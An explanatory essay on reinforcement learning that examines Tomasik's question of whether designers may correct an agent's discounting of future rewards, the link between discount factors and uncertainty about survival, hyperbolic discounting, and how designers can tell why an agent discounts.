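# Whether designers may alter an artificial agent's time discounting of future rewards

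## What does it mean to correct an agent's discounting?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns without being shown the right answer. It tries something, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts what it does next. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and, in recent years, the language models behind chatbots. Many of these programs give a score less weight the later it arrives, which is called discounting. This is sensible if the program may stop running before the late score arrives. If the designers know that the program will keep running, discounting starts to look like a mistake that they can correct. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik asked whether they may correct it. His interest was moral, because he thinks that what happens to such programs may matter, very slightly,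 for the programs' own sake.

### How an agent weighs the future

The agent is the learning program, and its environment is everything it interacts with. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, divides this interaction into steps. On each step the agent observes the environment's state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that may be negative. In the survey's example, an agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives 7 units and lands in state 15. One move later it is back in state 65 and takes action 2 again, but this time it receives 5 units and lands in state 44, because the result of an action depends partly on chance. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the agent learns by searching for a policy that brings in as much reward as possible over the long run.

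All of this is arithmetic. Whether a reward corresponds to any feeling in the agent is a separate question. For now, saying that an agent "prefers" one outcome to another means only that its calculations lead it to pick that outcome.

An agent that maximises reward "over the long run" needs a rule for adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The simplest rule is a plain sum up to a fixed step h, r₀ + r₁ + … + r_h, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. Rewards after step h are ignored. This suits a task with a hard deadline, but often nobody knows in advance how long an agent will run, and a plain sum without an end point can grow without limit. The standard solution is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, which gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …. The weights shrink exponentially, so the total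 stays finite. Alternatively, the agent can maximise its average reward per step over an endless run. Early gains then have no effect on the average, so an agent that collects large rewards in its first thousand steps scores no better than one that doesn't, if both do equally well afterwards. Because all these quantities depend on chance, the agent maximises their expected value.

The choice among the three objectives can change which action is best. Kaelbling and colleagues drew a small environment with three possible opening moves. An agent that adds up its rewards over five steps should choose the first, an agent with γ = 0.9 the second (worth 59.0, against 58.5 for the third), and an agent that maximises its long-run average reward the third. If γ drops to 0.2, the discounting agent switches to the first move.

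As a rule of thumb, engineers often translate γ into an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) gives the example of γ = 0.99, for which the horizon is 100 steps. The formula is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so an agent with γ = 0.99 gives the infinite future as much total weight as 100 undiscounted steps. A reward 100 steps away still carries more than a third of its full weight, so the horizon is not a cut-off.

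The designer usually sets γ without any input from the agent. Tomasik's essay ends with a short program that learns to walk home along a sidewalk of ten squares, and the settings at the top fix its discount factor at 0.95 before the agent takes a step. Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, the survey from which Tomasik took the three objectives, write that γ needs manual tuning, and warn that a low value produces short-sighted policies and can make a robot's movements unstable. Other designers use a formula. *XQCfD* (2026), a paper on faster training methods, calculates γ from the length of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) and keeps the result between 0.95 and 0.995. An episode of 500 steps gives a γ of 0.99.

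Language models are currently the main exception. According to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, nearly all frameworks for training them set γ to 1, which is mathematically harmless because every answer ends. Designers who do discount may do so for reasons unrelated to the future itself, such as making answers shorter. In the experiments of *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), language models trained with discounting gave shorter answers and were on average as accurate as models trained without it.

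A discount factor γ below 1 can have quite different origins. Kaelbling and colleagues mention that it can be read as an interest rate, as the probability that the agent survives another step, or as a mathematical trick to keep an infinite sum finite. Discounting is a form of caution only if γ is read as a survival probability.

### Fifty now or a hundred later

An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 must choose between a reward of 50 now and a reward of 100 after 100 steps, and the choice affects nothing else. The agent weights the later reward by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, so it values the 100 at about 36.6 and takes the 50.

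The agent would have waited for the 100 if the delay had been 68 steps or fewer, or if its designer had set γ slightly higher, at about 0.9931 or above, with the delay still at 100 steps. Such tipping points are common. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fork with two branches, where the agent goes left when γ is below 0.5 and right when it is above.

Agents with the other two objectives respond differently to the same offer. An agent that maximises its total reward over a fixed horizon takes the 100 if the horizon extends to step 100 and the 50 if it stops at step 99. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward is indifferent, since a single reward of either size does not change an average over infinitely many steps.

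Tomasik's problem arises when we ask how good the choice was for the agent. Suppose that the rewards stand for experiences, and that 100 is an experience twice as good as 50. Tomasik favours the view that "an experience is an experience no matter when experienced", so the later one should count in full, a position philosophers call temporal neutrality. By that standard, the agent lost half of what it could have had by taking 50 now instead of 100 later. Yet the agent prefers that trade, and Tomasik does not think we can dismiss it as a present self robbing a future one, because he thinks the future self would agree that the trade was right. Anyone who wants to do well by the agent therefore has to decide whether to follow the ethical assessment or the agent's own preference.

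Tomasik tentatively suggests that the agent may discount only to cope with uncertainty. It would no longer want to discount if it were certain that the future would resemble the past and that it would still exist. People who understand the program better than the agent does may know that both conditions hold, in which case Tomasik concludes that they can rightly "override its apparent preference". In the example, they could rightly treat the later reward as worth 100 and the choice of the 50 as a mistake due to lack of information.

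He adds in brackets that nothing is completely certain, since the laptop running the agent might crash. If it crashes before step 100, the agent was right to take the 50.

### Four kinds of correction

To "override" an agent's discounting could mean at least four things, which differ in how much they change the agent itself.

The mildest correction is to *evaluate*. The designers leave the agent as it is and correct only their own estimate of how well it is doing. They count the later reward at 100 and record that an agent that took the 50 got 50 units less than it could have. The estimate can still affect the designers' decisions, such as which of two environments to run the agent in.

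Designers *inform* the agent when they give it better evidence and let it choose again. This works if the agent learned its caution about late rewards from experience. An agent that has learned to expect that late rewards often won't arrive can revise that forecast when they start arriving. In the standard design, however, evidence does not change γ, which is a constant in the formula the agent uses to learn its forecasts. An agent with γ = 0.99 would still value a reward of 100 due in 100 steps at 36.6 after seeing a thousand delayed rewards arrive on time.

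To *overrule* the agent is to choose in its place. For example, the designers might withdraw the offer of 50 or block the action that would collect it, so that the agent receives the 100 after 100 steps. The agent's valuation has not changed, so it will go for the 50 again at the next opportunity unless somebody stops it.

Finally, designers can *rewrite* the discounting. If they raise γ above 0.9931, an agent that has adapted to the new value waits of its own accord. A trained agent usually needs further training to adapt, because it learned its existing policy under the old γ. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system that OpenAI had trained to play the video game Dota 2 with an effective horizon of 180 seconds of game time, or a γ of 0.9993. The researchers resumed the skilled agent's training with longer horizons. It won more often than it had at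 the point where they resumed, up to the longest horizons they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains tapered off. They wanted a stronger player and treated γ as one more setting to experiment with.

Tomasik's passage has traces of several of these. Its heading, on whether ethics should discount an agent's future rewards, raises a question about evaluation. The idea that the agent would stop discounting if it had certainty implies that somebody has informed it. "Override", in ordinary English, suggests going against a choice, and so overruling or perhaps rewriting. Tomasik does not choose among these meanings, though they have different consequences for the agent. Revising an estimate of the agent's welfare takes nothing away from it, but removing an option does, and changing γ alters every later choice that involves a delay, including choices where the old caution was appropriate. A reason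 that is good enough for revising the estimate may therefore fall well short of justifying either change to the agent's choices.

### Whose problem it is

How much of this is a moral question depends on whether the agent's rewards matter morally. If they do, the agent has interests, and correcting its discounting means acting on its behalf, possibly against what it would choose. If they do not, there is no welfare to evaluate, overruling the agent does not wrong it, and the other three corrections are design questions. The designer wants the program to pursue some goal over some period, and γ is right when it serves that goal.

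In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) argues that simple present-day reinforcement-learning agents deserve a "very small but nonzero" degree of ethical consideration. He holds that sentience comes in degrees and depends on how many mental operations relevant to wellbeing a system carries out, and how complex they are. He argues that present-day reinforcement learning reproduces, in simplified form, some important operations of animal brains that bear on how well an animal's life goes. He adds that even someone who thinks consciousness is all or nothing should allow some probability that these agents have it.

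Tomasik himself reports that many people reject this outright. Whitby, who has called for a debate on how people treat robots, dismisses worries about robot sentience, and Calverley denies that present-day systems are conscious in a morally relevant way. Livingston and colleagues would exclude both animals and reinforcement learners at the level of animals from the moral community. Some theories of consciousness also come close to ruling out consciousness in such systems. If consciousness depends on the particular electrochemistry of living brains, a program on a laptop is unlikely to have it. Tomasik finds that theory the least plausible of those he surveys, because it does not explain what the chemistry contributes. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls holds that a reward signal becomes conscious only when a creature has thoughts about it, and the Reducing Suffering essay accepts that Rolls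 would deny felt experience to a simple learning program. Tomasik replies that such reflection also comes in degrees.

For people who grant the agent some moral weight, how they view its discounting depends on what they think matters morally about the agent. Many agents learn from a prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward just received, plus the discounted forecast for the new state, minus the forecast for the old one. Tomasik suspects that pleasure, if there is any, belongs to the incoming reward r and not to the error δ. The discount factor γ multiplies only the forecast for the new state. Someone who cares about felt reward can therefore see γ as steering the agent towards some experiences and away from others without being part of any of them, and can ask whether it steers well. Someone who cares about whether the agent gets what it wants cannot treat γ this way so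 easily, because this agent's preference for 50 now over 100 later is one of its wants.

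## When does discounting amount to uncertainty about survival?

Tomasik suggests that an agent may discount only to cope with uncertainty. Discounting can be exactly equivalent to uncertainty about the agent's own survival. An agent that discounts by γ and cannot die assigns every policy the same value as an agent that does not discount but has a 1−γ chance of dying at each step. If γ = 0.99, that chance is 1 per cent.

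The same discount factor γ can represent either uncertainty or pure time preference. A mortal agent gives a later reward less weight because the reward may never arrive, which is uncertainty discounting. If an immortal agent gives the reward less weight merely because it comes later, that is pure time preference.

### The equivalence, step by step

Suppose that both agents follow the same policy. The mortal agent survives each step with probability γ, so it reaches step t with probability γᵗ, and it receives nothing after it ends. Its expected total reward is therefore r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the average reward that the policy brings at step t if the agent is still running. This equals the immortal agent's discounted sum. Since this holds for any policy, the two agents rank all policies alike.

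Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, give the proof in terms of the hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that the agent comes to an end. They multiply the probability of every move to a next state by e^(−λ), and the probability that goes missing is the chance of dying. If λ = −ln γ, then e^(−λ) equals γ, and for every policy, state and action:

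Value (no hazard, discounting by γ) = Value (hazard rate −ln γ, no discounting)

When the hazard rate is low, it nearly equals the chance of ending at each step. For γ = 0.99, the hazard rate is about 0.01005 and the chance of ending is 0.01.

An immortal agent that discounts and a mortal agent that does not should both choose 50 units now over 100 units after 100 steps. The immortal agent values the later reward at 36.6 units. If a thousand mortal agents all wait, about 366 will still be running at step 100. They will collect 36,600 units in total, which is the same 36.6 for each agent that started. If all thousand take the 50 instead, they will collect 50,000 units.

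If an agent discounts future rewards only because it might not survive to receive them, and its designers learn that it cannot end, its survival probability rises to 1 and so does the weight of every later reward. The same news gives an agent with a pure time preference no reason to discount differently. The equivalence between discounting and survival probability does not show which kind of agent designers have, or rule out that γ represents an interest rate. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives that rate as (1−γ)/γ, which is about 1.01 per cent per step for γ = 0.99.

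Designers also have to avoid counting the same risk twice. In the equation, discounting takes the place of the hazard, so an agent should not have both for the same risk. If an agent's training runs already have a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, its forecasts of future reward come to include that risk. If the designer also sets γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that is 100 steps away gets a weight of 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.13, and the agent values it at 13.4 although its true expected value is 36.6.

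### An unknown hazard rate

So far the agent has known its hazard rate exactly. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered an agent that faces a constant hazard but does not know how high it is. He wanted to explain why experimental subjects do not discount exponentially, but choose as if the hazard fell as the delay grew.

At hazard rate λ, the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt). An agent that is unsure about λ should average this chance over all the values λ might have, giving each value as much influence as it is probable. Sozou's best-known case uses an exponential prior, in which the probability density of each hazard rate is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Low hazards are the most probable, higher ones become steadily less so, and the mean is k. Integrating over all λ from 0 upwards gives:

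∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The average of these exponential curves is a hyperbolic curve. Fedus and colleagues also list the result for a uniform prior, where all hazards up to some maximum are equally probable. The table compares three agents that each have an expected hazard of 0.01.

| What the agent believes about its hazard rate | Weight of a reward after 100 steps | Weight after 1,000 steps |
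|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| It lies between 0 and 0.02, all values equally probable | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Exponential prior with mean 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Uncertainty about the hazard makes the agent more patient, and far more patient at long delays. Suppose the hazard is either 0.001 or 0.019, with equal probability, so the mean is again 0.01. After 100 steps, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of still running if the hazard is low and a 15 per cent chance if it is high. After 1,000 steps, the chances are 37 per cent and almost zero. The average at 1,000 steps is 18 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the low-hazard case. A late reward has value only if the agent survives to collect it, and an agent that survives that long nearly always had a low hazard. The high-hazard case cannot offset this, because the chance of survival cannot fall below zero.

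*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives a formula for how fast the average hazard falls among agents that are still running. With an exponential prior of mean 0.01, it is 0.01 at the start, 0.005 after 100 steps and about 0.0009 after 1,000. An agent that keeps track of its own survival can revise its estimate of the hazard in the same way.

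In the running example, the agent with the exponential prior gives the later reward a weight of 0.50, so it is indifferent between 50 now and 100 after 100 steps. A designer could match that weight with a γ of about 0.9931, but matching the agent's weight at 1,000 steps would require a γ of about 0.9976. No single γ reproduces the caution of an agent that does not know its hazard, so a designer who wants to preserve that caution has to change the shape of the discount function as well as its steepness. Alternatively, the designer could remove the agent's uncertainty about the hazard. Ali (2023), in *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an agent that can estimate the hazard of its environment can go back to a single γ suited to it.

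Hyperbolic weights also allow the infinite sums that γ was supposed to prevent. Schultheis and colleagues prove that under 1/(1+kt), an agent that collects at least some fixed positive reward at every step of an endless task has an infinite expected total. The agent is certain to die eventually, but the prior puts so much probability on hazards near zero that the agent's average lifespan is infinite. A slightly different prior, with less probability near zero, makes the total finite. Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only tasks that end.

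### A test in Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues checked the equivalence in a small simulated environment, Pathworld. The agent chooses one path and walks until it reaches the end or dies. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end, so path 2 offers 2 units after 4 steps and path 10 offers 10 units after 100. They trained the agent with hyperbolic discounting in a version of Pathworld where it could not die. They then compared its estimates of the paths' values with the paths' undiscounted values in a version where it could die. In that version, they drew a new hazard rate for each episode from an exponential distribution with mean k = 0.05 and did not reveal it to the agent.

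Under Sozou's formula, path i is then worth an average of i/(1 + 0.05i²). Paths 4 and 5 tie for best, at 2.22 units each. The table gives each agent's mean squared error, which is the squared gap between its estimate and the true value, averaged over the paths. For the last column, the researchers instead drew the hazard from a uniform distribution with the same mean. Dashes mark combinations they did not report.

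| How the agent discounts | Error, exponentially distributed hazard | Error, uniformly distributed hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.235 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 | – |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 | – |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1.281 | – |
| Exponential, γ = 0.975 | 0.566 | 0.266 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 1.461 | 0.470 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 2.253 | – |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 2.288 | 4.029 |
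| Exponential, γ = 0.75 | 2.809 | – |

When the agent's prior matches the real distribution of hazards, the error almost vanishes, as the mathematics predicts. More surprisingly, the agent with γ = 0.95 does worse than the agent with γ = 0.975, even though the first has the average hazard right (a known hazard of 0.05 corresponds to a γ of about 0.951) and the second underestimates it by half. The agent with γ = 0.95 also picks path 3, worth 2.07, over the better paths 4 and 5. Knowing the average hazard isn't enough when the hazard varies, because the safe episodes contribute most of the value of the long paths.

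The results in Fedus and colleagues' paper only partly support their conclusion that hyperbolic discounting is preferable even when the agent's prior is wrong. When k is twice the true value, the hyperbolic agent still beats every exponential agent they tried, but when k is half or four times the true value, it does worse than an exponential agent with a well-chosen γ of 0.975. Under the uniform hazard, its lead over that exponential agent is small (0.235 against 0.266). The exponential agent also picks one of the two best paths, although it values path 4 at about 2.67 and path 10 at 0.80, when the true values are 2.22 and 1.67. These errors don't matter for the single choice in Pathworld, but they would if the agent had to choose between path 10 and another option worth 1 unit, or if its designers wanted to know how well off it was.

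Pathworld was built to favour hyperbolic discounting, with a hidden hazard and a real conflict between near and distant rewards. In 19 Atari games, the hyperbolic agent did better than a strong existing program in 14, but it did about equally well when it acted on ordinary exponential values. The benefit came from learning forecasts for many discount factors at once.

### Rewards that vanish, change or come early

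An agent can be sure it will survive and still doubt the other condition in Tomasik's suggestion, that the future will resemble the past.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird waiting beside a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows, which will eat unripe berries, may arrive first and take them all. If the crows come at a constant hazard rate r and the berries ripen at time T, the bird should multiply their value by e^(−rT). The same formula applies to the risk of death, although here the bird loses only the berries. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* applies it to stored food that another animal may raid and to loans that a borrower may not repay. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) distinguish both the risk of losing the food and the risk of the animal dying from pure time preference,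 which would remain even if everyone agreed that the payoff was certain.

For a single reward, the arithmetic is the same whether the agent or the reward might disappear. The difference matters when there are many future rewards. The agent's death removes every later reward at once, so one γ can represent that risk for all of them. Other hazards may affect only some rewards. If crows threaten the raspberries but not the worms, a single γ will discount the worms too much or the raspberries too little. Independent hazards add up, so ruling out one removes only its share of the discounting. For example, designers who know that the agent's laptop will keep running still have to account for the crows.

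A changing environment is a weaker reason to discount than a dangerous one, because rewards can change for the better. Suppose that at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that the promised 100 is replaced by another reward, due at the same time. After 100 steps, the probability that the original is still on offer is 0.366. If the replacement is always worth nothing, the offer is worth 36.6, as before. If the replacement is worth 100 on average, perhaps because it is equally likely to be 0 or 200, the offer is still worth 100 and there is no reason to discount it. The agent should wait whenever replacements average more than about 21. The possibility of change therefore justifies discounting only to the extent that the agent expects changes for the worse.

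Dasgupta and Maskin are mainly interested in a third possibility, that the reward will come but the agent doesn't know when. The raspberries will probably ripen at time T but may ripen earlier. A second bush, too far away to watch at the same time, has blackberries that are worth more and will probably ripen later. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if the bird ever finds the two bushes equally attractive, it prefers the blackberries before that moment and the raspberries after it.

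Suppose a bird can wait for raspberries worth 50, due at step 100, or blackberries worth 75, due at step 200. Crows threaten either bush with a hazard of 0.01 per step. Seen from the start, each bush has a 0.4 per cent chance of ripening at each step before its due date. At the start the blackberries are worth 28.0 and the raspberries 23.7, since the blackberries have an 80 per cent chance of ripening early. If neither has ripened by step 100, much of that chance has gone. The raspberries are now worth 50 and the blackberries 40.8, so the bird should switch. The switch looks impatient, but the bird is right both times. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model cannot produce this switch, because a creature that sees a reward survive should lower its estimate of the hazard and become more willing to wait.

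The uncertain date does not by itself create discounting. If there is no risk of crows taking the fruit, Dasgupta and Maskin's formula gives each bush its full value no matter when the fruit ripens. Designers who know that the agent and its rewards are safe therefore don't need to know when the rewards will arrive.

Dasgupta and Maskin use their model to interpret experiments with pigeons. A pigeon chose between a small amount of food soon and a larger amount later, and could switch before the small amount arrived. The food never came early, so the pigeons had no good reason to switch from the larger amount to the smaller, but many did. Pecking a third key disabled the option to switch. Few pigeons used this key much at first, but after many rounds, many of those that had often switched came to peck it regularly. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that the birds' impatience evolved to suit environments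 where food often comes early, and persisted in a laboratory where it never did. The pigeons learned to work around the urge without losing it, and Dasgupta and Maskin find it puzzling that animals seem to have no mechanism for switching off an urge that experience has shown to be misplaced.

### What the equivalence takes for granted

Discounting by γ is equivalent to uncertainty about survival only if the agent assigns zero value to dying, its actions don't affect its chance of dying, and it is neutral about risk.

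The mortal agent's sum leaves out the steps after its end, which is equivalent to giving each of them a reward of 0. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) finds the same assumption in a theoretical model of a generally intelligent agent. The probabilities that this agent assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall works like a chance of death. The agent behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although its design doesn't specify that number. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes the shortfall as the chance of entering a permanent state where the reward is always 0.

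Whether 0 is a sensible value for ending depends on the range of rewards the designer chose. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no experience is worse than having ended. If they run from −1 to 0, no experience is better than having ended, so an agent that can end itself has a reason to do so.

An ending that is itself bad can also reverse a choice. Suppose that a robot can take 50 now at its charging station or climb a tower and wait 100 steps for a reward of 150. It has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down at each step in either place. A breakdown at the station carries no penalty, but one on the tower sends the robot crashing to the ground, which counts as −20. An agent that ignores the crash and discounts with γ = 0.99 values the wait at 54.9, so it climbs. But the robot has a 63.4 per cent chance of breaking down before step 100, so the true value is 54.9 − 12.7, or 42.2, and it should take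 the 50. *Deterministic control of randomly-terminated processes* (2013) restores the equivalence by subtracting the chance of ending times the penalty for ending from the reward at every step. On the tower, the deduction is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 per step. Discounted with γ = 0.99, these deductions add up to the missing 12.7.

If a breakdown reduced the robot's reward by 20 wherever it happened, it would lower the value of both options equally and the choice would stay the same. The discounted value would still be a wrong estimate of how well the robot could expect to do, which matters to designers who only want to evaluate its welfare.

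The hazard must also be the same whatever the agent does. The proof multiplies every policy's reward at step t by the same chance of survival, which is incorrect if some policies are more dangerous than others. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), the chance of termination depends on the costs the agent has accumulated, so the discount factor changes from step to step.

Finally, the equivalence is between expected values. The immortal agent is certain to receive its 100, while the mortal one has a 36.6 per cent chance of receiving 100 and otherwise gets nothing. Only a risk-neutral agent values that gamble at 36.6. Sozou made this assumption explicitly, and *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that it excludes any dislike of waiting itself.

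Suppose an agent has no pure time preference and knows that it has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step. It dislikes risk and values an outcome by its square root, so 100 counts as 10 and 50 as about 7.07. Given a choice between 50 now and 100 later, it would wait at most 34 steps for the 100, while a risk-neutral agent facing the same hazard would wait up to 68. Anyone who assumed the agent was risk-neutral and inferred the hazard from its choices would get about 2 per cent per step, twice the real figure.

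## How can designers tell why an agent discounts?

An agent may take a reward of 50 now over 100 after 100 steps because it expects to have ended by then. Or it may face no risk and take the 50 because its designer set γ = 0.99 to make training run smoothly. The Reducing Suffering essay bases its case for overriding the choice on the suggestion that the agent discounts "in an effort to deal with uncertainty". Designers therefore have to know why an agent discounts before they can say what it would do if it knew what they know.

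An agent may prefer near rewards because of a belief about its survival, an inaccurate model of the environment, noisy forecasts, a setting that keeps learning stable, or pure time preference. The previous section covered survival and pure time preference. The other three can lead to the same choice even if the agent is certain to survive and does not mind waiting.

### Inaccurate models

Some agents plan by estimating from experience how likely each action is to lead to each state, then searching this model of the environment for the best policy. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) asked how far ahead such an agent should look when it has little data. They separated two discount factors. The evaluation γ is part of the task and sets how much later rewards count. The agent uses the planning γ when it searches its model,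 and designers may set it lower than the evaluation γ. The planning loss is the reward, weighted by the evaluation γ, that the agent gives up by following the policy it found instead of the best one.

A lower planning γ saves computing time, but it can bring in more reward only if the agent's model is inaccurate. Suppose that the path to the reward of 100 carries a 1 per cent risk of breakdown at each step. An agent that tries 20 steps has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no breakdown, in which case it estimates the risk at zero. Without discounting, it then expects the full 100, although the true value is 36.6. Such errors multiply over a long plan. And because the agent picks whichever plan looks best in its model, it tends to pick plans whose value the errors exaggerate.

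Jiang and colleagues treat this as overfitting, the mistake of adapting too closely to accidents in a small sample. A lower γ limits the mistake because it leaves fewer policies to choose from. At γ = 0 only one policy can be best, namely the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state (if there are no ties). As γ rises, more policies could be best in some environment or other. For a γ close enough to 1, an agent with 10 states and 2 actions has at least 256 such policies, out of 1,024 possible ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss is no larger than:

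(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) · R_max + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² · √(log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n)

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be best at γ. The first term is the loss from planning less far ahead than the task requires, and it is zero when γ equals the evaluation γ. The second is the loss from errors in the model. It grows steeply with γ, since 1/(1−γ)² rises from 100 to 10,000 between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, but it shrinks as data accumulate. The best planning γ usually lies between 0 and the evaluation γ, and rises as the agent learns more.

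Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with an evaluation γ of 0.99 and let agents build models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short random walks. With little data, agents often did better with a planning γ below 0.99, and the best value tended to rise with the number of walks. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replicated the result. *POMRL* (2022) reports that the best γ also rises when the agent relies more heavily on correct prior information about its environment. Designers can therefore use their own knowledge to make up for data the agent has not collected.

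Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, interpreted a low planning γ differently. If an agent expects that at each step, whatever it does, the environment will jump to a random state with probability w, its choices don't affect what follows a jump. It can therefore ignore jumps when it compares policies, and discount the rest of the future by a factor of γ(1−w) per step. An agent with an evaluation γ of 0.99 that plans with 0.9 thus chooses as if its model had a 9 per cent chance of no longer applying at each step. This is close to Tomasik's second condition, that the future resembles the past. But the agent need not represent any such chance, since it is the designer who distrusts the model and lowers γ to allow for it.

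### Noisy forecasts

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes an agent that is perfectly patient but still behaves as if it discounted. The agent gives equal weight to benefits at all dates, but it has to estimate future benefits by simulating them. These simulations are right on average but get noisier the further away the event is. The agent knows this, so it combines each forecast with what it expects of such events in general, and gives more weight to the general expectation when the forecast is less reliable.

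Suppose that benefits of this kind average μ and vary around that average with variance σ². If the noise in a forecast has variance ν at a delay of one step and grows in proportion to the delay, the agent's estimate of a benefit u at delay t is on average:

μ + D(t) · (u − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = ν/σ²

If μ is 0, the estimate is u/(1 + αt), which is hyperbolic discounting. With α = 0.01, the agent values a reward of 100 that is 100 steps away at 50 on average. An agent that is unsure of its hazard rate, with an exponential prior of mean 0.01, also values that reward at 50.

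An agent with noisy forecasts differs from one that doubts its survival in how it values distant benefits that are smaller than usual. Noise pulls its estimates towards the typical benefit. If the typical benefit is 60, it values a distant 100 at 80 and a distant 20 at 40. An agent that doubts its survival would mark both down. Designers who know what the agent regards as typical could therefore tell the two apart by checking whether it overvalues small distant benefits.

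Gabaix and Laibson also predict that such agents become more patient as they gain experience, get better at forecasting, or have more time to think. These agents would not want to bind themselves in advance, because their problem is poor foresight rather than poor self-control. But many of the pigeons that Dasgupta and Maskin discussed learned to peck a key that removed their option to switch, which is evidence against noisy forecasts as the explanation of their impatience.

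### A setting for stable learning

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaGamma* that γ has two roles. If the goal is to maximise a discounted sum, γ is part of the goal. If designers instead care about the undiscounted total, γ is part of how the agent makes its estimates, and setting it below 1 makes them less erratic but less accurate about the distant future. The usual values are 0.99 and 0.995.

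The benefit arises because the agent learns from a prediction error in which γ multiplies the forecast for the next state. Any error in that forecast is also multiplied by γ as it passes into the forecast for the state before. After 100 steps back, an error of 10 shrinks to 3.7 if γ = 0.99 and to less than 0.001 if γ = 0.9. If γ = 1, it does not shrink. A designer can choose 0.99 for this reason without any opinion about how long the agent will survive.

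An agent that learns its own γ from experience can appear cautious about late rewards when its low γ has another cause. Wang and colleagues added a small network that chose a γ between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. In one version, they trained this network to reduce the agent's prediction errors on held-out data. The average γ fell to 0.9, the lowest value available, in all three environments they reported. A low γ makes the agent's learning target depend less on its later forecasts, so the measured error falls even if the agent has learned nothing about the future. An observer could easily have mistaken the low γ for evidence that the agent had learned to distrust late rewards. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training γ to match the rewards the agent had collected over several steps.

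### Would the agent stop if it were certain?

Tomasik supposes that an agent with certainty "would no longer want to discount". Designers can therefore test why an agent discounts by making it certain and seeing whether it still takes the 50.

| Why the agent takes the 50 | What it becomes certain of | Does it now wait for the 100? |
|---|---|---|
| It estimates that it may not survive | It will still be running at step 100 | Yes |
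| Its designer lowered the planning γ because its model was inaccurate | How its environment works | Only if somebody raises the planning γ |
| Its forecasts are noisy | The later reward is exactly 100 | Yes |
| Its designer fixed γ = 0.99 to stabilise learning | Anything | No |
| It has a pure time preference of the same strength | Anything | No |

An agent that multiplies each later reward by its estimated chance of surviving to receive it passes the test, because the 100 counts in full once that estimate reaches 1. The agent with noisy forecasts also passes, but only if it becomes certain that its forecast is accurate. Learning that its laptop won't crash doesn't change how much it discounts, since it never allowed for a crash. An agent with a fixed γ fails whatever it learns, because its observations don't change γ.

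Better knowledge of the environment may remove only part of a planning agent's discounting. If the agent plans with 0.9 while the evaluation γ is 0.99, perfect knowledge removes the reason for the gap but gives no reason to go above 0.99, which the task specifies. Evidence also removes only one of the two equal discounts in the agent that counts the same 1 per cent risk twice, once through its training runs and once through γ. If its runs stop ending early and it keeps learning, the value it gives the reward of 100 rises from 13.4 to 36.6 and stays there.

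When an agent with a fixed γ discounts because of uncertainty, the uncertainty may be its designer's. Suppose a designer estimates a 1 per cent chance of a crash at each step and sets γ = 0.99 for that reason. The agent itself has no estimate of the chance of a crash that anyone could correct. Tomasik also writes that animals discount because of uncertainty, and in their case evolution takes the designer's place. Natural selection may have favoured impatience because food often disappeared, and an animal can inherit that impatience without any belief about how often this happens.

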